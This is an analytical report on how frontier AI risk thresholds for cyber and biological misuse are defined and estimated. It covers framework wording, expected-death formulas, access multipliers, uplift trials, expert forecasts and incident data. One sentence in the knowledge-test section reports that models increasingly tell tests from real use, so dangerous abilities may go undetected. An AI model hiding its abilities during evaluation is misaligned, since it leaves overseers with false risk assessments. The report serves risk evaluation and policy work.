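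OpenAI has a different problem, because it has described its High level for cyber in two ways. The *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, including by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. In a later post about its defences, OpenAI said the level covers models that can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that advised a skilled hacker through a stealthy attack on a factory, but automated nothing, would be High under the later description but might not be under the framework's wording.

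The wording of the Critical level has changed in a similar way. The framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in many critical systems "without human intervention". When OpenAI placed its Astra model at this level in September 2026, it described an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A week-long attack in which a hacker steps in twice would fit the second phrase but not the first. The newer wording was probably meant as a plain summary for the public, and it doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI applied a looser test. Still, anyone checking the classification would have to know which description to use.

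*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, expressed moderate concern about the thresholds, especially for cyber. It also objected that the framework was not much of a commitment because OpenAI generally didn't state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

### No number for acceptable risk

Clearer wording would still not show how much risk a developer is willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment that examined this question, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

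The assessment distinguished three degrees of precision in how a company states its risk tolerance. The company can describe an unacceptable outcome in words, attach a probability to that description, or put numbers on both the severity and the probability. The assessment found no tolerance of the third, fully quantitative kind in OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI has part of a numerical risk threshold. Its older framework includes numbers in its definition of severe harm but doesn't state how probable such harm may be before the company must hold a model back. A complete threshold might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that OpenAI's models contribute to an attack with more than 1,000 deaths. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and that its tiers quantify what models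 can do. But it gives no maximum probability, and the only number in its tiers is 2021, the year of the tools used for comparison.

Developers can reply that a numerical limit would only appear rigorous. If nobody can estimate the chance of a mass killing to within a factor of ten, a company could produce an estimate just below its limit. A capability threshold is harder to manipulate this way because other testers can repeat at least some of the tests.

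The reply is partly right, but a capability threshold also implies a tolerance for risk. OpenAI sets Tier 2 at help for novices, so it accepts models that lower barriers for experts without the safeguards it would require at the higher tier. That may be sensible, but the accepted risk could be one death per century or a thousand deaths per century, depending on how many of those experts want to kill and how often they would succeed, and the threshold includes neither figure.

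## Estimating expected deaths from misuse

Researchers have tried to estimate three figures that capability thresholds omit, namely how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed, and how many people each successful attack will kill. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capabilities but harder to check reliably.

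### The formula

For each kind of attack, the calculation is:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × probability of success × deaths per success

The AI's share is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, added up over all kinds of attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) used this calculation, building on work by Koessler and colleagues and on a method described below.

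AI can change any of the three factors. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing extreme AI risks, recounts Karnofsky's argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. AI could provide the missing skills to people who have the motive. That would mainly raise the probability of success in the formula, but it might also raise the number of attempts, since people rarely start something they expect to fail at.

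The AI's share should be a number of deaths, not a percentage. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Attacks as chains of stages

The probability that an attack succeeds is the hardest factor to estimate directly, so researchers split the attack into stages that must all succeed and multiply the stages' probabilities. Each probability is the chance that someone who has completed the earlier stages completes the next one. The table shows an invented attack with four stages, 20 attempts a year and 200 deaths per successful attack.

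| Case | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | Stage D | All four | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 4 |
| AI helps with A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0018 | 7.2 |
| AI helps with C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 12 |
| AI helps with both | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0054 | 21.6 |

The AI raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points at stage A and only 20 at stage C, but its help with C increases expected deaths more because it triples that stage's probability. Even guaranteed success at stage A could only double expected deaths, since half of all attackers already pass it. A model can therefore score very well on a test of an easy stage without adding much risk. Anterola and colleagues see this problem in biology, where existing tests mostly measure knowledge, while practical and physical barriers still stop most attackers.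 They add that AI and laboratory automation are weakening those barriers.

Helping with both stages adds 17.6 expected deaths, more than the sum of the two separate effects, which is 11.2. Many experts Righetti (2025) interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* compared the defences against such attacks to layers of Swiss cheese. Removing one layer raises the risk, and removing several can multiply it.

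An attacker is more likely to complete a stage if there are several routes to try. Suppose an attacker can try three independent ways to complete stage D, each with a 0.1 chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, so the chance of completing the whole attack without AI rises from 0.001 to 0.00271. An assessor who considered only one route would miss almost two thirds of the risk. Blocking one route would lower the chance of completing the stage only to 0.19. But if trying one route rules out the others, perhaps because a failed attempt alerts the police, the chance stays at 0.1.

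### Eight expected deaths and a threshold of 50

In the example, the AI's help with stage C adds 8 expected deaths a year. That is well below California's threshold of more than 50 people, even though each successful attack kills 200. The average is low because successful attacks are rare: one would occur about every 17 years with the AI's help and every 50 years without it.

The 8 is a yearly average and the 50 is the size of a single incident, so the two are not comparable. Many separate murders can add up to a high yearly figure without any of them coming near the threshold of 50.

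Regulators in other industries often avoid this by pairing a number of deaths with a frequency. Koessler and colleagues cite British limits for transporting dangerous substances, under which an accident with 1,000 deaths is unacceptable if its probability is above 1 in 10,000 a year and acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are far stricter, and even a probability of 1 in a billion a year is unacceptable. Governments evidently disagree about tolerable risk by several orders of magnitude, even where they have good data.

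A limit must also specify which risks it covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same in total. If an AI developer applied an overall limit separately to each of ten kinds of attack, it could accept ten times the intended risk.

### The six-step method

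Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to get from a test result to an estimate of harm:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. In their cyber example this gives 560 combinations, which they narrow down using past attacks and plausibility.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the stages of the attack and the harm per success.
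3. Estimate these figures without AI, mainly from historical rates and case studies.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how the figures would change if an AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each figure from the experts' ranges and calculates the total harm.

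The simulation produces a range of totals, so an assessor can say, for example, that there is a 10% chance of more than 100 expected deaths a year.

Murray and colleagues tested their third step by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and sending the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of data. The method is slow because the fifth step can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. According to Anterola and colleagues, a panel of human experts estimated the AI's effect in only one of them.

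### The July 2026 estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues estimated how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through its developer's servers. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided the total among ten kinds of attack, then estimated how many more attempts AI would bring and how often those would succeed. The result was $67.9 billion a year in added harm.

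The paper's authors call their inputs "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting assumptions, and present the result as an illustration. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to total $500 billion. They left out the simulation step, so the result has no range of its own.

The estimate uses a success rate of 0.60 for attacks on large companies because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages, taken from *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, gives a rate of 0.084, about one-seventh as high. The paper making the estimate notes this conflict but doesn't resolve it. Using the lower rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

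The total doesn't fall further because $49.65 billion of it comes from simpler crimes, such as phishing, email fraud and basic malware. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of the advanced hacking ability that cyber thresholds are meant to detect.

The calculation also counts only the additional attempts that AI causes. The example for ransomware attacks on large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, and $4 million of harm per success. AI adds 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, which cause $12 billion of harm. If the existing attackers also used the model and reached a 60% success rate, they would cause another $20 billion of harm, which the calculation leaves out.

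None of these figures is an estimate of deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's rate of about $13 million per death prevented, $67.9 billion is equivalent to roughly 5,200 deaths, but most of the money represents fraud and theft that kill nobody. Estimating deaths from cyberattacks would require separate scenarios for targets such as hospitals and water systems.

### Release conditions as a multiplier

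A model's capability class usually stays the same however its developer releases it, but expected harm depends on who can use the model. To account for this, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm the AI adds by an access factor, which is 1 for ordinary public access.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added cyber harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
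| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Nearly 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted users depends on the attacker. An unskilled criminal rarely passes an identity check, but a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate company. In the four-stage example, publishing the weights would raise the expected deaths due to AI from 8 a year to 16. Keeping the model internal would reduce them almost to zero, but the 4 deaths a year expected without AI would remain.

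The multiplier is the product of four fractions, plus an allowance for leaks. The fractions represent how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability the safeguards leave them, how heavily they can use it, and how often monitoring misses them. If the fractions were 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the allowance were 0.005, the multiplier would be 0.015.

That is about what a developer would need to bring the central estimate down to $1 billion a year. The paper takes the $1 billion figure from California's SB 53, but acknowledges that the law applies it to a single incident rather than a yearly total. The multipliers in the table are also the paper's own assumptions. Nobody has shown that vetting reduces exposure this much, so the paper recommends treating the multipliers as targets for auditors to check.

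### Biology, with and without a number

Anterola and colleagues set out the stages of a biological attack but do not estimate the expected number of deaths. Sophisticated attacks succeed so rarely that none of the three factors in the formula can be estimated from observation. Experts can estimate the factors themselves, but there are too few attacks to check their estimates against. There is also no test that covers the whole chain of stages, still distinguishes between the best models and is widely accepted by researchers.

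Righetti published a numerical estimate of expected deaths from epidemics started deliberately by one person or a group of up to five. His model multiplies the number of people with various educational backgrounds by the shares who have the technical skill, would avoid being stopped and would try in a given year. It then factors in the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

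He compared today's risk with a hypothetical AI that gave another 10% of science graduates the key technical skill and helped with planning. Without further safeguards, the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (90% range 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The median estimates from eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, were 2,000 and 8,000 deaths a year.

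The 2,000 and 14,000 are the medians of his simulations. The high results are much further from the median than the low ones, so the mean would be considerably higher, perhaps four times as high if the uncertainty is lognormal. An assessor who wants the mean number of deaths should therefore check whether a report gives the mean or the median.

Righetti's figures are useful because they show that, under his assumptions, the expected toll can be in the thousands even if there is no attack in 99 years out of 100. But the higher range spans a factor of about 250, so a regulator couldn't use it to check whether a company had stayed within a limit of, say, 5,000 expected deaths. Anterola and colleagues have good reason to leave a number out of a scheme meant to be enforceable.

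### Invented precision

Critics can object that such estimates look far more exact than they are. If each stage probability in the four-stage example could be half or double the stated value, the 4 expected deaths without AI could be anything from 0.25 to 64. Independent errors partly cancel, but errors with a common cause don't, as when all the experts overestimate how hard practical work is for beginners.

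Murray and colleagues reply that a number is easier to prove wrong than a word like "significantly". If a model predicts ten times as much damage and no increase appears, the modelers have to revise it. Numbers also show which stage experts disagree about.

This defence works well for common crimes but badly for rare ones. In the example, the chance of ten years without a successful attack is 55% if the AI helps with stage C and 82% if it doesn't. Ten years without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether the AI had tripled the risk.

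*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) suggests using wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, where data are scarce. A precise figure would imply more certainty than the data support.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which considers how wars not involving great powers could affect terrorism, uses words from British intelligence assessments instead. It rates AI-assisted planning as "likely or probable" to increase attempts and success rates, with a "realistic possibility" of greater severity. These phrases describe how likely an increase is, not how large it would be, so a 1% rise in attempts could get the same rating as a tripling.

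### Attackers who adapt

Engineers developed this kind of calculation for machines, which don't adapt to the people inspecting them. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that it is generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists gather information and research their options before deciding what to do. In a reply to critics, they add that analysts' estimates may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

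Suppose there are two ways to carry out an attack, only one would work, and analysts don't know which. They might put the chance of success at 50%, but an attacker who can find out beforehand will succeed almost every time. AI could widen the gap between the estimate and the actual success rate by helping attackers find out.

Defenders of the method can remove some of the error by asking experts about a well-prepared attacker who picks the best available route, instead of an average attacker. But the experts still can't account for what only the attacker knows. Righetti notes that many specialists also want such analyses to include qualitative considerations, because terrorist attacks are relatively rare.

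### Stages that succeed together

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage also gives the wrong result if assessors use the average attacker's chance of success at every stage. Suppose half of the people who reach stage C are skilled, with a 0.19 chance at each of stages C and D, and the other half are unskilled, with a 0.01 chance at each. The average is 0.1 at both stages, and multiplying the averages gives 0.01. The true chance of completing both is 0.0181, nearly twice as high, because most of those who get through stage C are skilled.

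The remedy is to estimate the chance of success at stage D only among people who have completed stage C. That chance is 0.181, and 0.1 × 0.181 gives the right answer. Anterola and colleagues plan to do this for biology by estimating each skill level separately, but their cyber model leaves out such links between stages.

The factors in the formula can also affect each other. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success may lead more people to attempt attacks, which their method doesn't yet capture. If tripling the chance of success also doubled the number of attempts in the example, expected deaths would rise from 4 to 24 instead of 12.

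### Defensive benefits left out

AI also helps defenders detect fraud and find software flaws before criminals do. Anterola and colleagues set this benefit to zero in their main estimate, so the estimate represents gross harm. They concede that the omission matters most for simple crimes, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. Those crimes also account for most of the harm in their estimate.

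The paper estimates that if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from simple crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, far above the paper's $1 billion benchmark. This supports the paper's conclusion about public access, provided defensive AI doesn't also stop the more advanced attacks.

### What an estimate can decide

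A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to estimate low, and small adjustments compound. Reducing each of the four stage probabilities by 20% would cut expected deaths from 12 to about 5. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor, so that nobody estimates the total directly, and having regulators verify the results.

They would also let estimates inform decisions without determining them. For instance, if an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This seems right for estimates of total deaths, because they depend on how many people will attempt misuse, which nobody knows well.

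Comparisons within one kind of attack are more reliable because some of the unknown figures cancel out. In the example, help with stage C triples expected deaths and help with stage A multiplies them by 1.8, whether 2 people or 2,000 attempt the attack each year. A developer can use these ratios to decide which ability to test or restrict first, even if it can't tell whether the total risk is acceptable.

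## What tests, trials, experts and incidents can show

The main ways a developer can estimate how much its model would help a killer are to test what the model knows, run trials in which people work with and without it, ask experts for their judgement, and study past incidents. Most of the published evidence concerns biology, where developers fear the highest death tolls.

### Knowledge tests

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners published in 2025. Virologists wrote questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a test-taker scores only by selecting every true statement and no false ones.

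Expert virologists averaged about 22% on a test that gave them 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them use anything except AI models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was better than 94% of the experts, even on questions from their own specialties.

Models have improved since then. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own evaluation. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 models that anyone can download, using only the questions without images from a newer version of the test. The best of them, GLM-5.2, also scored far above experts, with 56.4% against their 21.1% on the same questions. The two sets of questions differ, so these scores don't show that downloadable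 models have caught up with Claude Mythos Preview.

The all-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and experts. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets all six statements in a question right 26% of the time. At 90% per statement, the figure is 53%. A model with a fairly small advantage over an expert on each statement can therefore score twice as high.

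A low score on such a test is good evidence against a high risk class, because a model that knows much less than a virologist probably can't stand in for one. A high score is weaker evidence for a high class, since it shows only that the model has one of the things an attacker would need. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that companies used to rely on below-expert scores to help rule out risks, but can no longer do so on most biology tests. On another SecureBio test, about pathogens that could serve as weapons, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference score of 31%.

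A low score is useful only if the model performed as well as it could. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Refusals can also hide an ability, because the Virology Capabilities Test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A developer that tests a model with its refusals in place may therefore underestimate what the model knows.

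### Why answering questions differs from doing the work

In a test, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory may not notice that something has gone wrong or know which details to mention. The novice also has to do the physical work, find the right materials and recognise when the model gives a bad answer.

Reflection AI's results show why being able to recognize a good answer matters. Its Beam model averaged 27.9% on one computer-based biology task, but scored 51.6% when graders counted only the best of three attempts at each problem. An expert who could pick out the best attempt would benefit from the higher score, while a novice who couldn't would get something closer to the average.

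Zhang and colleagues measured part of this gap by giving the tests to people. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with several AI models. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did computer-based tasks under one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

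On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI, far below the experts, and 27.7% with it, slightly above them. Across all the tests, the paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices who could consult several models scored 25.3%. A model's own score can overstate what an untrained person could achieve with it, even on a purely written task.

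In the one test where AI didn't help, the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. Novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, not a meaningful difference. AI may help with that task largely by finding the right document, in which case an attacker who already had it would gain less.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

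People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to a comparison of such trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described Opus 4's performance as "significantly greater" than that of Google search and earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

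The design suits a capability class well because removing the safeguards let Anthropic measure what the model could do, and the internet group provided a baseline. But with 8 to 10 people in each group, one or two unusually able participants can change the average a lot, so the true ratio could be well above or below 2.53.

The ratio also compares marks for written plans, so it doesn't mean that an attack would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed. A plan that covers nine of ten necessary steps may get 90% of the marks and still have no chance of working.

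Anthropic later began counting critical failures, the mistakes that would stop a plan from working. In a 2026 trial with PhD-level biologists, plans made with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both sets of plans would usually fail as written. If an attacker had a 50% chance of noticing and fixing each mistake, a plan with 4.3 of them would succeed about 5% of the time and one with 6.6 about 1% of the time. The 50% figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one.

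### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. From June to August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without instruction, on five harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. The staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used AI.

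The researchers had decided beforehand that the main result would be how many people completed all three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main result, one fewer person succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the comparison group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

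Success was so rare that the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

AI did seem to help people get further. The tasks were split into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it uses far more of the data. The most plausible reading is that AI helped modestly.

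Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The participants also may not have used the models well. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment.

The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, buy materials, hide what they were doing or combine the separate tasks into one process. But they had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home. METR, in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in real life.

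### Why a null result ages quickly

Participants in the laboratory trial used the best models of mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. By December 2026 these were several generations old.

If the trial had found a large benefit, that finding would probably still apply, because newer models can usually do what older ones could. A finding of no benefit is less reliable for newer models, because it may reflect a weakness that developers have since fixed.

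Hong and colleagues found that in one of the core tasks, the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants had to complete all three tasks to succeed, so failure in one could hide good help with the others. Suppose 60% of participants complete the first task, 15% of those complete the second, and 60% of those complete the third. Then 5.4% complete all three. A new model that raised only the second figure, to 60%, would raise the total to 21.6%.

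The paper warns against using its results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. It notes that specialised biology tools released since the trial make fewer errors of this kind, and that people are getting better at using AI.

Trials will probably always lag behind new models. METR says four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. It suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are still a good guide. This would work only for models whose weights aren't public, because the company can still tighten their safeguards after release if a trial's results are worrying.

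### A small trial from November 2026

Trials of newer models are not necessarily better. Before releasing the weights of Beam, Reflection AI ran a trial that gave twenty people without a science background five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available for download.

Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help with biological weapons.

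That conclusion goes further than the trial can support. No group worked without AI, so the trial couldn't measure how much either model helped beyond what the internet provides. It could only compare the two models. Reflection AI needed that comparison for a decision based on marginal risk, but the difference came mostly from one person.

Ten people are also too few to rule out rare successes. If 5% of novices could produce a good plan with a model, there would be a 60% chance that none of the ten did. Rare successes matter for malicious misuse because one user can do harm even if most fail, so the score of 56 deserves more attention than the median of zero. It might reflect a talented participant, a lucky line of questioning or real help from the model, and repeating the trial with more people could show which.

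Most of these trials tested novices, at least partly because novices are easier to recruit than experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that assessors should report uplift separately for different kinds of user. A well-funded group may benefit relatively less from AI because it is already capable, but a small improvement could matter more in its hands. The paper also warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. The 2.53 from Anthropic's planning trial and the 1.42 from the laboratory trial measure different things, so they don't show that uplift fell.

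### What experts predicted about epidemics

Trials measure how AI changes people's performance, but not how many people will die as a result. Some researchers have asked experts to judge how changes in performance would affect the number of deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

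Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had already happened by April 2025.

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute asked 77 people a similar question after o3 had reached that level. The median was again 0.3%, rather than 1.5%. The participants and the exact question were different, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable. But the results suggest that experts attach more importance to a test score when it is hypothetical than after a model has achieved it. The experts may have decided that the test was a worse guide to danger than they had thought.

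The 2025 survey is more useful for comparing safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaks and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. Even if all three risk estimates are wrong, the experts could still be right that these measures would remove most of the increase.

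### Testing the experts

Unlike forecasts of rare epidemics, which are almost impossible to check, forecasts of a trial can easily be compared with its results. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 participants to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial before the results were known.

| Forecasters | Success with AI (median forecast) | Success with internet only (median forecast) |
|---|---|---|
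| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners. There were only 17 of them, so their poor result could partly be chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that subject knowledge makes someone good at estimating probabilities.

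After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7%, based on their answers, if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. They expected a fivefold improvement in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces many other obstacles.

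Estimates in the first survey varied widely around the median. A quarter of the participants put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high. The definition of a human-caused outbreak also included laboratory accidents, so an assessor can't use the median as the risk of deliberate killing without adjusting it.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

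*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from a much larger survey, which questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, but experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

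The experts estimated that if governments and companies did nothing new, 18 of the 24 risks would each have a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years. For the category that includes weapons and cyberattacks, their estimate was 21% (95% confidence interval: 15.1% to 27.5%), or 12% with "pragmatic" measures to reduce the risks.

The 21% covers any outcome in the top severity band, "catastrophic", which means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify, so the 21% is not the chance that AI will help someone kill a million people.

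These harms are very unequal. Putting a million deaths in the same band as $100 billion implies a value of $100,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation uses around $13 million per death, which would make $100 billion equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, under 1% of a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that different experts may have had different harms in mind. The published averages don't show how much of the 21% refers to deaths.

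The category is also broader than the misuse that a developer's risk class is meant to cover, because it includes governments' autonomous weapons as well as criminals using chatbots.

The percentages are averages of what people believe, as Saeri and colleagues say, not observed frequencies. If no catastrophe of this kind happens by September 2030, that won't prove the 21% estimate wrong, since it allowed a 79% chance of that result. A few alarmed participants can also raise the mean a lot. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. The Delphi study reports means and the epidemic surveys report medians, which accounts for some of the difference between their results.

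The choice of participants probably raises the figures too. They were specialists in AI risk, many of them volunteers, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The 18 risks also can't be combined into one total, because a single AI-assisted attack could count under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability. It would therefore be wrong to treat the risks as independent and calculate, for example, that a 10% chance of each means an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

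The study is more reliable for ranking risks. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked in the top three for severity, and more experts named them among their top concerns than any other risk. These results support putting them high on a list of risks to examine, but they don't justify putting any particular model in a high risk class, because nobody asked the experts about particular models.

### What incident databases record

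Of the four kinds of evidence, only incidents consist of actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection started in 2020, draws mainly on news reports that people submit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar service that searches the news automatically.

Both include deaths, but many were accidents, such as when an Uber test car hit a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Entries about deliberate misuse mostly concern fraud, fake images and harassment. Attackers are known to have consulted a chatbot in only a few killings, and those cases don't establish that they needed it. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on frequency and severity remain limited even for well-documented crimes that use AI-generated content, such as scams and blackmail.

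A chatbot's role in a death from deliberate misuse is especially easy to miss. The police may never look at the killer's conversations with the chatbot, and the company that has them usually doesn't learn what the user did next. Someone has to connect the death to the conversations and make that connection public, which current incident-reporting laws often don't require a company to do.

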